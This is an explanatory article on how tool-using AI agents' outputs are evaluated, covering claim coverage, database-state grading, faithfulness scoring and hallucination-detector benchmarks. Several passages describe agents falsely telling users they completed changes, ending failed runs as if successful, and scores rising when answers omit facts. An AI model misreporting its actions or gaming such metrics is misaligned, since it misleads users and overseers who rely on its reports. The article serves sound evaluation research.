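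Completion rate has the opposite problem, because it counts wrong answers the same as right ones. The larger trained model answered far more often than the smaller one but did slightly worse on numeric match. If unanswered tasks count as zero, the 9B model trained on reasoning matched 36% of the numbers on the tasks it answered (6.35/17.5), and the 9B model trained without reasoning matched 10% (8.25/86). The first model probably answered mainly the easier tasks. Scoring only runs with correct tool calls creates the same selection problem.

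The scoring method may also partly explain the low numeric scores. Ouajdi and colleagues match numbers by position. If the reference says "Sales rose from 120 to 150 in 2024" and the answer says "In 2024, sales rose from 120 to 150," the scorer compares 120 with 2024, 150 with 120, and 2024 with 150, and gives a perfect answer 0 out of 3. Their token F1 splits text only at spaces, so "London" and "London." would count as different words. These rules affect every model, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

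### Claim coverage in MCP-Atlas

An answer to a longer request may get some facts right, get others wrong and leave some out. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each reference answer into claims that a judge can check one at a time. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks written by people. Agents work with 220 tools on 36 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools but requires only 2 to 8 of them, and the request names none of them.

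In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the start date and locality of the user's advertising campaign with the highest engagement. The reference answer has five claims. The first two give the paper's title and abstract. The other three state that three campaigns tie at 15% engagement and give their start dates and localities.

An LLM judge compares the final answer with each claim separately and gives 1 for fulfilled, 0.5 for partially fulfilled or 0 for not fulfilled. Coverage is the average:

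coverage = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A task passes with a score of 0.75 or above. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports that on the advertising task GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign data. It scored (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4 and failed. Coverage depends only on whether a fact appears, so GPT-5 scored 1.0 even though it presented one campaign as the answer and mentioned the other two in a closing note.

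An output can pass even if it contains a false statement. With four claims, an agent could report three correctly, misstate the fourth and pass with a score of exactly 0.75. A wrong fact lowers the score no more than a missing one. Coverage also works like recall without precision, because the judge looks only for the listed claims. An agent that adds an invented sixth fact to five correct ones still scores 1.0.

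The judge's prompt counts a number as matching if it is within 5% of the one in the claim. This tolerance suits distances and populations, but applied literally to years, it would accept 1950 in place of 2022. The prompt also requires an exact match where precision is critical to the claim, so the judge has to decide when the tolerance applies.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first in Scale AI's latest results with a pass rate of 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the first two are effectively tied. Older scores aren't directly comparable because in April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% in the earlier results and 69.8% in the updated table. When Bandi and colleagues scored the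 same answers with three different judges, each model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points.

Coverage ignores how the agent found its facts, so a valid route that the task's author didn't foresee gets full credit. To learn why runs fail, Bandi and colleagues add a separate diagnosis. For every failed task, a language model reads the whole trajectory next to a reference trajectory and assigns one main cause from a list of 11. The diagnosis never changes the score. Across 20 models and about 6,900 failures, 36.7% of the causes were tool-call problems and 63.3% were what they call cognitive problems:

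| Tool-call causes | Share (%) | Cognitive causes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool use | 10.5 | Stopped too early | 18.7 |
| Poor recovery from errors | 10.3 | Misunderstood the task | 15.1 |
| Wrong tool | 9.0 | Combined results wrongly | 12.0 |
| Malformed arguments | 6.9 | Misread a response | 7.6 |
| | | Invented facts | 4.1 |
| | | Faulty logic | 4.1 |
| | | Broke a constraint | 1.7 |

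An agent that stops too early has usually left out calls it needed, which counts against invocation correctness. Counting early stopping as a call error raises the share of failures due to calls to 55.4%, so it would be wrong to conclude that nearly two-thirds of failures happen after correct calls. The causes closest to errors in output quality are wrongly combined results, misread responses, invented facts and faulty logic, which together account for 27.8%.

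The diagnosis is more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have similar pass rates, 76.8% and 79.1%, but their failures have a different mix of causes. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of failures due to each cause shows that stopping too early fell from about 8.4% of all tasks to 0.8%, while wrongly combined results rose from about 2.0% to 5.2%. The newer model gathers more of what it needs but makes more mistakes in combining it.

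Since the diagnosis covers only failures, it can't identify runs that passed despite bad calls. Each failure also gets one label, so a run in which the agent used the wrong tool and misread a result is counted under only one of those errors.

### Grading the changed record

For many requests, the output that matters is a change in a database. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A scorer that compared the agent's message with a reference message would pass this run.

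*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark built on ThinkingBox, with 507 tasks at five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the company's database. A second language model plays the customer and reveals details, such as a booking number, only when the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with a stored "golden" database. Any wrong, missing or extra change fails the run, but the order of the tool calls doesn't matter.

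On 30 tasks, an LLM judge also checks the agent's final message, for instance to see whether it kept confidential hotel information private. If a task has m checks, each worth 0 or 1, the result is their product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A run scores 0 if any check fails, unlike in MCP-Atlas, where correct claims can make up for a wrong one. Reviewers also confirmed that an agent that does nothing fails every task, unlike in the customer-service benchmark, where an unchanged database was enough to pass some tasks.

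Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every task. Four of the strongest did as follows:

| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks passed at least once (%) | Tasks passed all 20 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score nearly the same on average, but Opus repeats its successes much more reliably. Opus never passed 106 of the tasks, but Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so most of those 106 can be solved.

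An agent's own account of a run is weak evidence that the run succeeded. Across 12 models, Li and colleagues counted 79,853 failed runs. In 80.88% of them, the agent had made at least one call that changes records and ended the conversation normally. Even if a scorer that accepted all of these runs also accepted all 41,827 successful ones, only 39% of the runs it accepted would be successes. This scorer is deliberately crude, and a judge that read the full trajectory would probably catch some of these failures.

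Li and colleagues also sort the failures by cause and attribute 79.9% to tool use, compared with 36.7% in MCP-Atlas. Much of the gap could come from their sorting rules. They classify each failure by the first rule that applies, starting with unrecovered tool errors, so a run with both a failed lookup and a false final report counts only as a tool failure.

Grading the database doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. On 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false about it and still pass, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also used these pass-or-fail results as a training reward, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 51.7% to 60.8%. Where the result doesn't depend on the message, such training doesn't reward a model for describing its actions accurately.

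Comparing whole databases can also have the same problems as exact match. In Microsoft's example, the golden booking contains the text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". If the agent entered "Quiet room, not near the elevators or ice machines" instead, it would fail the comparison unless the tool standardised the wording.

Other benchmarks also grade the records an agent changes. The earlier tau-bench covers customer service, and *Agent-Diff* (2026) has 224 tasks in scheduling, messaging and file management. Microsoft's STATE-Bench adds a separate rubric for the quality of the user's interaction with the agent, so a run can score well on the change but poorly on how the agent handled the conversation.

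### Answers that change or take many forms

Stored temperatures soon go out of date. If the reference answer is this morning's reading of 14 °C and London has since warmed to 17 °C, the scorer will fail an agent that calls the tool and reports the result correctly, but pass one that repeats the morning's reading without calling the tool.

The most common solution is to avoid questions whose answers change over time, as GTA does. Scale AI also requires stable answers in MCP-Atlas, and fills its databases and document stores with fixed data. Some questions include a date for the same reason, such as one about the two most populous US cities "as of 2025". However, Bandi and colleagues warn that the live servers can still change without notice, which could make some tasks impossible or trivial.

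The alternative is to work out the answer when scoring. Bandi and colleagues describe a benchmark, MCP-Universe, whose evaluators fetch the correct answer in real time. For the weather request, such an evaluator would call get_temperature itself and compare the agent's answer with the new reading. The two calls happen at slightly different times, so a fast-changing value such as a share price needs a tolerance or a recorded timestamp. A mistake in the evaluator's call would also make every correct answer look wrong.

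A single stored reference doesn't work for requests with many good answers. "Find me a hotel in London for Friday under £150" might have fifty, and the reference would match only one of them. A program can instead check the properties that any good answer must have: the hotel exists, it has a room on Friday, and the price is below £150. Two other benchmarks, Toolathlon and MCPMark, use verification scripts of this general type. Someone has to write each script, and Bandi and colleagues point out that this work has kept such benchmarks below 250 tasks.

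A judge that rates the whole answer without a list of claims is cheaper and accepts answers in any form, but according to Bandi and colleagues it may score a wordy answer differently from an equally correct short one. ThinkingBox leaves out tasks with several defensible outcomes, and MCP-Atlas requires a single correct result. High scores on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle requests like the hotel search, where it has to choose among several acceptable answers.

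## How is an output checked for hallucination?

A hallucination check compares the agent's claims with what its tools returned. It needs only the record of the run, not a reference answer, so developers can use it on live requests, for which nobody has written one.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, however, so two published hallucination rates may measure entirely different things.

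### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the observations the agent received support every claim in it. It is factual if its claims are true. Suppose a stuck sensor makes get_temperature return 14 °C for London when the real temperature is 17 °C. The output "It is 14 °C in London" is then faithful but not factual. If the agent ignored the reading and guessed 17 °C, its output would be factual but not faithful.

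Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, measured both in the same models. Their grounding test asks for a long answer based only on a supplied document. Their parametric test asks short factual questions without any tools, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Four of the 15 models scored as follows:

| Model | Grounding (%) | Parametric (%) |
|---|---|---|
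| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

OpenAI's o3 was much better than Claude Opus 4.5 at recalling facts but much worse at keeping to the contents of a document. Claude declined more of the recall questions (14.0% against 1.9%), but that doesn't explain the gap in recall, because o3 was also right more often on the questions it attempted (58.2% against 35.5%).

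Faithfulness is usually the fairer test of a tool-using agent's reporting, because the agent cannot know that a sensor is stuck. The user still gets a false temperature, so a developer who scores the agent only on faithfulness also needs to check the tools.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) adds a third kind, instruction hallucination, for outputs that break a stated requirement such as a length limit. These faults belong under instruction adherence.

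### Hallucinated calls and hallucinated outputs

An agent can also invent part of a tool call, for example by requesting a tool that doesn't exist or adding an argument the tool doesn't accept. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, define three rates for such errors:

- The tool-selection hallucination rate (TSHR) is the share of requests for which the model picks a nonexistent or wrong tool.
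- The tool-usage hallucination rate (TUHR) covers only the requests with the right tool. It is the share of those with an invented argument name, a missing required argument or a wrong value.
- The overall hallucination rate (OHR) combines the two: OHR = TSHR + (1 − TSHR) × TUHR

In one test, Qi and colleagues renamed the arguments of the correct tool. Llama-3.1-8B then picked a wrong tool for 26.4% of requests and made an argument error in 26.8% of the rest. Its OHR was 26.4% + 73.6% × 26.8% = 46.1%.

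Despite the word "overall", this formula does not depend on what the agent tells the user. If the agent makes a correct call but misreports the result as "It is 11 °C in London", OHR is zero. If it makes a call for the wrong city and truthfully reports "It is 11 °C in Manchester", that counts as a hallucination. OHR therefore measures whether the tool calls are correct, and a low value is not evidence that the agent reports its results accurately.

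The rate is still useful for testing calls. Qi and colleagues tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, with reasoning mode off. The models picked a wrong tool 3.9% to 8.6% of the time when the tools had their original names, and 19.6% to 31.4% of the time when the correct tool had an unfamiliar name but the same description. "Hallucination escape" is the paper's term for a fix that lowers the rate for one set of tool definitions but raises it for others, with no improvement on average.

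### Checking an output claim by claim

The standard way to check the output itself is to split it into claims and test each one against the observations. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant what they ordered this month and whether it has arrived. The assistant calls the right tool, which returns this table:

| Order | Item | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Kettle | £40 | Delivered |
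| 102 | Lamp | £25 | In transit |
| 103 | Desk | £60 | Cancelled |

The assistant answers: "Your kettle cost £40 and your lamp cost £25. The lamp has arrived, and it has a two-year warranty. Your three orders come to £125."

The scorer first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "it has a two-year warranty" becomes "the lamp has a two-year warranty". It then finds the relevant observation for each claim. This run has only one observation, but a longer run may have dozens. Next it decides whether the observation supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

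| Claim | Evidence in the table | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle cost £40 | Order 101 | Supported |
| The lamp cost £25 | Order 102 | Supported |
| The lamp has arrived | Order 102 is in transit | Contradicted |
| The lamp has a two-year warranty | None | Silent |
| The three orders come to £125 | 40 + 25 + 60 = 125 | Supported |

Finally, the scorer divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims:

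faithfulness = supported claims / all claims = 3/5 = 0.6

The £125 total is a valid claim, although 125 appears nowhere in the table. A scorer that only searched the observation for each number would reject it and score the answer 2/5 = 0.4. The dataset behind *TRACER* (2026) links each sentence of an answer to the tool turn and passage that support it, and labels the sentence's relation to that support as quotation, compression or inference. The total would be labelled an inference, so a checker would know to redo the addition instead of looking for the number.

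The warranty claim may be true, but the agent had no evidence for it. Agents also produce claims like this when a tool fails and they make up the missing information. If the scorer counted only contradictions as errors, the answer would score 4/5 = 0.8. In an extreme case, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems that search for relevant passages and place them in the model's prompt, but 0.978 for a version that received no passages. The scoring software, DeepEval, treated a claim as faithful unless the context contradicted it, which an empty context cannot do.

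Whether a table supports a claim can depend on how complete the table is. If the tool returns every order from this month, the table supports the claim "You ordered nothing else this month". If the tool returns only the three latest orders, the table neither supports nor contradicts that claim. The scorer needs the tool's description to tell these cases apart.

The answer also fails to mention that the desk was cancelled, but this omission doesn't change the ratio. If the assistant deleted its two bad claims, it would score 3/3 = 1.0 even though the customer would still be expecting the desk. The £125 total is faithful, but it makes the omission worse because it includes the desk's price. Catching the omission requires a separate check for completeness, such as the list of required facts that MCP-Atlas uses.

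The score also depends on how finely the scorer splits the text. If it treats the two prices as one claim, the answer has two supported claims out of four and scores 0.5. A comparison between agents should therefore use one splitting method for all of them.

### From FActScore to FACTS Grounding

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised this kind of scoring in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences containing one piece of information each, and checked whether Wikipedia supported them. The score is the average share of supported facts, excluding requests the system declined to answer.

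Splitting the text into atomic facts mattered because true and false facts often share a sentence. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which had a search engine. Checking each biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. The systems they tested are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that also generates atomic facts and then validates them.

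FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption fails in the order example, since a customer would probably care more about the lamp's arrival than the kettle's price.

FActScore only approximates factuality, because it checks facts against Wikipedia whether or not the system ever saw the page. It also counts a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported facts and found that about a quarter were missing from the relevant page rather than contradicted by a sentence on it. One was a film that Wikipedia didn't connect with the actress. Another 10% were annotation errors, in which the fact often appeared on a different page.

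*Ragas* (2023) measures faithfulness by applying the same ratio to the context the system received. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into one or more statements, then, in a second prompt, judges whether the context supports each statement. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number supported. For an agent, the context is its observations. Ragas has since grown into a larger set of scorers. Databricks offers them on its data platform and lists faithfulness separately from tool-call accuracy and tool-call F1.

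*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test from Google, with 1,719 requests written by people, each paired with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A response fails if it evades the request or if it contains even one claim that needs support from the document and doesn't have it. For example, if the user asks why revenue fell and the model answers only that the company faced challenges, the response fails even though the document supports it. The rule against evasion catches the worst omissions, but a response that answers most of the request can still pass while leaving out an important fact.

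The all-or-nothing rule makes long answers much less likely to pass. If each of the 20 claims in a response independently has a 98% chance of being supported, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. A model could therefore score 0.98 on the Ragas ratio and 67% on FACTS Grounding with the same rate of unsupported claims.

The second version of the benchmark, which produced the grounding scores in the table above, keeps the requests but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so second and third place are tied. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led with 67.71% according to a 2026 issue of the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, but that figure averages grounding with three other tests, so it can't be compared with these scores.

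The grounding scores may be too low. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published rates allow the counts to be worked out:

| | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

The human raters accepted 252 of the 320 responses, or 79%, while the two judges accepted 70% on average. If those responses are typical, the leaderboard understates the share of faithful responses by several percentage points. The rankings are more reliable than the absolute scores, provided the judges make the same kinds of mistakes for every model.

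### Classifiers, judges, spans and typed values

All of these measures need a scorer to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An entailment classifier is a small model trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These three predictions correspond to the three verdicts in the order example. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a version of the faithfulness ratio that uses HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier from Vectara, to identify unsupported claims.

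Classifiers use little enough compute to run on every output. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that specialised classifiers either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some claims require. A classifier with the second limitation could confirm that the lamp cost £25 but still reject the £125 total, because checking the total requires adding three prices from different rows.

An LLM judge can do the addition and read a much longer record. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes a judge that receives the whole conversation, with tool executions, and rates the latest response on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. A response passes at 0.5. One of the labels is "Neutral/Mixed", and if that is the middle level, an answer with some invented claims can pass. A developer who wants every claim supported would need to raise the threshold or score the claims one by one.

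In span labelling, the scorer marks the exact words that lack support, such as "has arrived". This shows a developer where the error is, and it can also help the scorer catch more errors. Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts on about 400 responses with human ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 73% of the ungrounded responses when it gave one verdict on the whole response, and 21% when the prompt had it work span by span. The span-by-span prompt also led it to reject more of the grounded responses, 22% instead of 7%.

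The same change helped the other two judges less. GPT-4o accepted 65% of ungrounded responses, down from 94%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 79%, down from 95%. Both agreed most with the human raters when given a different, JSON-based prompt. These are 2024 models judging answers about documents, so newer judges may gain less from span labelling. Agent runs with many tables and calls may also be harder for all judges to check.

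Exact matching of typed values uses an ordinary program instead of a model. The program stores each value with its type and record, such as a price of 25 pounds for order 102, and compares it with the same field in the output. Unlike a text search for "25", it doesn't match a price to a quantity or a house number. The comparison gives the same result every time and suits structured outputs.

If the output is free text, the values have to be extracted first, and that step can introduce errors. The program also needs a rule for every calculation, such as adding up prices, and it can't judge a claim without a matching field. On the order report, it could confirm the two prices and, with a rule for sums, the total. It could catch the false claim of arrival if someone had specified that "arrived" means "Delivered". A language model would have to judge the claim about the warranty, or the developer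 could flag every claim without a matching field. Using a program for the values and a language model for the remaining claims limits the model's mistakes to those claims.

### Detecting hallucinations without evidence

When an evaluator has no observations to check against, for instance because a commercial agent hides its tool results, it can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They should agree if the model knows the answer, but will often differ if it is guessing. Cherif credits SelfCheckGPT with formalising this idea as a hallucination detector.

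In Cherif's version, the model answers five times with some randomness, and a program splits each answer into claims. The agreement between two answers is the number of claims they share divided by the number of distinct claims across the two. If one answer gives £40 for the kettle and £25 for the lamp, and another gives £40 for the kettle and £35 for the lamp, they share one of three distinct claims, so their agreement is 1/3.

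Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "14 °C" and "fourteen degrees" count as the same answer, and then measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

In the simplest form, each p is the share of answers in one group. If three of five answers give 14 °C, one gives 11 °C and one gives 9 °C, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H ≈ 1.37. Five different answers give the maximum of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, and five identical ones give 0. A high H suggests that the model is unsure.

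Low entropy shows only that the model's answers are consistent. If the model misreads the same row of a table five times and answers 11 °C each time, entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. The same happens when a faulty tool returns the same false reading on every run.

Qi and colleagues provide evidence that consistency can come from habit. They gave each model the same request ten times without a list of tools, and measured how often it named its most common choice. Then they restored the list but replaced that tool with an equivalent one under another name. Llama-3.1-8B picked a wrong tool 18.3% of the time on the fifth of requests where it had been least consistent, and 79.0% of the time on the fifth where it had been most consistent. When the list still contained the original tool, the rates were 5.0% and 5.8%.

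The experiment concerns tool calls, and the ten samples came from a different prompt than the errors did, so it doesn't directly test agreement checks on outputs. But it does show that a model can be most consistent where it is most often wrong. A model that strongly tends to call a delivery "on its way" might repeat that phrase in every sample, whatever the status field contains.

In Cherif's own results, agreement between samples detected hallucinations only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.638. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer did slightly better, at 0.688. Semantic entropy and the LLM judge tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. The answers came from models with only about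 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

Repeating only an agent's final answer tests how consistently the model interprets one set of observations. Repeating the whole run also repeats the agent's actions, so it requires a test copy of the system. An evaluator can't, for example, cancel the same real order five times. When the observations are available, checking the answer against them is better than repeating it, because the check can catch an error that the model makes every time.

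### Checking the reasoning with TRACE

An agent can also hallucinate in the middle of a run, between one call and the next. TRACE, the scoring method in *Beyond the Final Answer*, looks for this by checking each of the agent's written thoughts against its evidence bank. After every call, TRACE adds an entry with the tool, its input and the observation. The bank after step t is therefore:

Eₜ = {(a₁, i₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, iₜ, oₜ)}

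where a is the tool, i the input and o the observation. At each step, an LLM judge decides whether the new thought follows from the bank as it stood after the previous step. If it doesn't, the step scores 1 for hallucination, and otherwise 0. The score for the run is the average over its steps.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles the customer's request in three steps:

| Step | Thought | Evidence so far | Hallucination? |
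|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need this month's orders." | None | 0 |
| 2 | "The lamp has arrived, so I'll look up its warranty." | Order table | 1 |
| 3 | "The warranty lasts two years, so I can answer." | Order table, warranty record | 0 |

The run scores 1/3. TRACE finds the false belief about the lamp at step 2, even if the final answer never mentions the delivery. But because it checks the agent's thoughts, it can miss an error that first appears in the answer, such as a mistyped price, so it complements a check of the output but can't replace one.

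TRACE also counts a thought as a hallucination if it relies on knowledge from outside the bank, even when that knowledge is correct. An agent that assumes from memory that London is in the UK could lose a point. The rule is meant to show whether agents use their tools, but it means the score measures strict faithfulness to the bank and is a poor guide to how many false claims an agent makes. At the first step the bank is empty, so the judge must assess the thought on its own.

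To test the method, its developers took reference solutions from GTA and inserted flawed steps, including hallucinated thoughts. They then compared judges that used the evidence bank with judges that read the plain trajectory:

| Judge | Without the bank (%) | With the bank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.95 | 95.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.68 | 95.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.59 | 93.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.42 | 95.40 |
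| o3-mini | 94.68 | 94.69 |

The figures are the share of steps that each judge labelled correctly. The bank raised the accuracy of three of the judges by four to seven points and barely changed o3-mini's. Accuracies in the nineties are less impressive if most of the steps were sound, and the same is true of raw agreement between a judge and a person. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

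The measure shows differences between real agents that answer accuracy doesn't. On GTA, Qwen-72B, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini all had an answer accuracy between 52% and 53%, but their shares of steps without hallucination, averaged over four judges, were 95.1%, 97.8% and 99.4%. Mistral-7B had the highest share, 99.9%, with an answer accuracy of 1.5%. Its runs usually ended with the conclusion that it couldn't continue, so they contained few claims that could be wrong. Faithfulness scores have the same weakness, because an answer can raise its score by leaving things out.

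The choice of judge can affect hallucination scores more than the differences between agents do. For runs by Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 68.2% of steps free of hallucination, while Llama-3.3-70B rated 95.2% free of it. Because judges can differ this much, scores from different judges shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

TRACE can also keep a separate bank for each agent in a multi-agent system and check every agent's thoughts against all the banks. In the travel planner example, the weather agent's bank would contain the original reading of 14 °C, so the judge would at least have the evidence to detect the misreport.

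## How well do detectors find hallucinations in agent runs?

A hallucination detector is a scorer that reads the record of a run and decides whether it contains a hallucination. To test one, researchers need runs where they already know whether there is a hallucination. They can insert errors into sound runs, which gives exact labels with little effort, or collect errors that agents made on their own and have people label them. Results range from catching about nine in ten errors on one benchmark to doing no better than guessing on another, and much of that difference comes from how the benchmarks were made.

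### Inserted errors in HaluCheck

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese with a section on agent runs. For that section, they took real runs from public datasets and had a language model change one turn in each, then adjust the later turns so that the run still made sense. Three models rated each edited run, and they kept only the runs that all three rated highly.

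The inserted errors are of three types:

- In a planning error, the agent acts on an unsupported premise. For example, it decides to search Australian films first because the actor is Australian.
- In a tool-use error, it invents a tool or an argument, or passes an input that doesn't fit the task.
- In a perception error, it makes the right calls but misreads the result. In one run, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8.

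Only perception errors are purely reporting errors, though they can occur mid-run as well as in the final answer.

The detector receives the tool definitions and the whole conversation. It answers "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and if it finds a hallucination, it names the first faulty turn. Half of the test runs contain an inserted error. An "uncertain" verdict earns half credit:

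accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × uncertain verdicts) / all runs

A detector that was always uncertain would score 50%, the same as one that guessed. On agent runs the models chose "uncertain" at most 2.2% of the time, so the rule hardly affects the results. Five of the 14 models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, English (%) | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | First faulty turn, English (%) | First faulty turn, Chinese (%) |
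|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.36 | 50.45 | 73.31 | 57.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.28 | 64.55 | 76.16 | 54.93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.93 | 46.05 | 69.64 | 68.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.80 | 50.00 | 71.83 | 50.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.80 | 49.85 | 54.32 | 51.96 |

In Chinese, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45% and 55%. The Chinese runs come from different datasets than the English ones, so the gap between Chinese and English scores may have little to do with language. Faulty labels explain only a small part of the gap. In a manual check, 84.1% of the Chinese edits and 92.2% of the English ones were valid. Even if every invalid edit left the run free of errors, a perfect detector would score (84.1 + 100)/2 ≈ 92% in Chinese.

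The figures for the first faulty turn cover only the hallucinated runs that the detector correctly flagged. Qwen3-30B can therefore have the best score for locating errors in Chinese even though its verdicts are worse than guessing. A detector that flags only the most obvious errors could do well on this measure.

The breakdown by type averages all 14 models:

| Inserted error | Runs flagged (%) | First faulty turn found (%) |
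|---|---|---|
| Perception | 83.9 | 51.6 |
| Tool use | 82.4 | 51.4 |
| Planning | 73.3 | 45.5 |

Detectors found misread results about as often as faulty calls, and more often than unsupported plans. (The turn figures are lower here, probably because they count missed runs as failures.)

These high detection rates seem to come with many false alarms. When half of the runs are sound, accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated runs flagged and the share of sound runs passed. The models flagged about 80% of the hallucinated runs, and their accuracy averaged 59.5% across the two languages. If both figures cover the same runs, the models passed only about 39% of the sound runs (2 × 59.5 − 80) and wrongly flagged the other 61%.

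### Natural errors in AgentHallu

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses errors that agents made on their own. Its 693 runs average 7.6 steps and come from seven agent frameworks working on questions from benchmarks such as GAIA and BFCL. Of these runs, 443 contain a hallucination.

A run counts as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible answer that differs from the reference answer. The label therefore depends more on correctness than on faithfulness. One category covers false information from the user, so an agent that accurately repeats what it was told can still count as hallucinating.

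The detector also has to name the step where the hallucination began, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. In one run, the agent mixes up three regions in its first step, passes the wrong values to a Python tool and gives a wrong final answer. The detector should name the first step, even though the user sees only the last one. Ten annotators identified these steps with help from solutions and suggestions written by language models. Before they discussed their disagreements, they agreed on 98.9% of the verdicts but only 77.9% of the steps.

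Of the 13 models tested on AgentHallu, GPT-5 was the most accurate at judging whether a run contained a hallucination, scoring 70.6%. Labeling every run as hallucinated would score 63.9% (443 of 693). Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the step responsible, at 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. That 41.1% can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.16% on HaluCheck, because AgentHallu counts a hallucinated run that the model missed as a failure, while HaluCheck excludes it.

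Accuracy in finding the step depends heavily on the type of error:

| Origin of the error | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4 | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| Human interaction | 50.7 | 39.7 | 43.8 |
| Retrieval | 45.1 | 26.8 | 30.5 |
| Planning | 25.4 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Tool use | 14.6 | 4.9 | 19.4 |

The tool-use errors are calls that are missing, unnecessary or conflicting, and calls with wrong arguments. An evaluator can catch many of these by comparing the calls with a reference, and so has little reason to rely on a detector for them.

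Errors in reporting are a small part of AgentHallu. The closest category, misrepresenting retrieved text in a summary, accounts for 46 of the 443 hallucinations. A detector could miss all 46 and still get a good overall score, so that score is weak evidence of how well a detector would check outputs.

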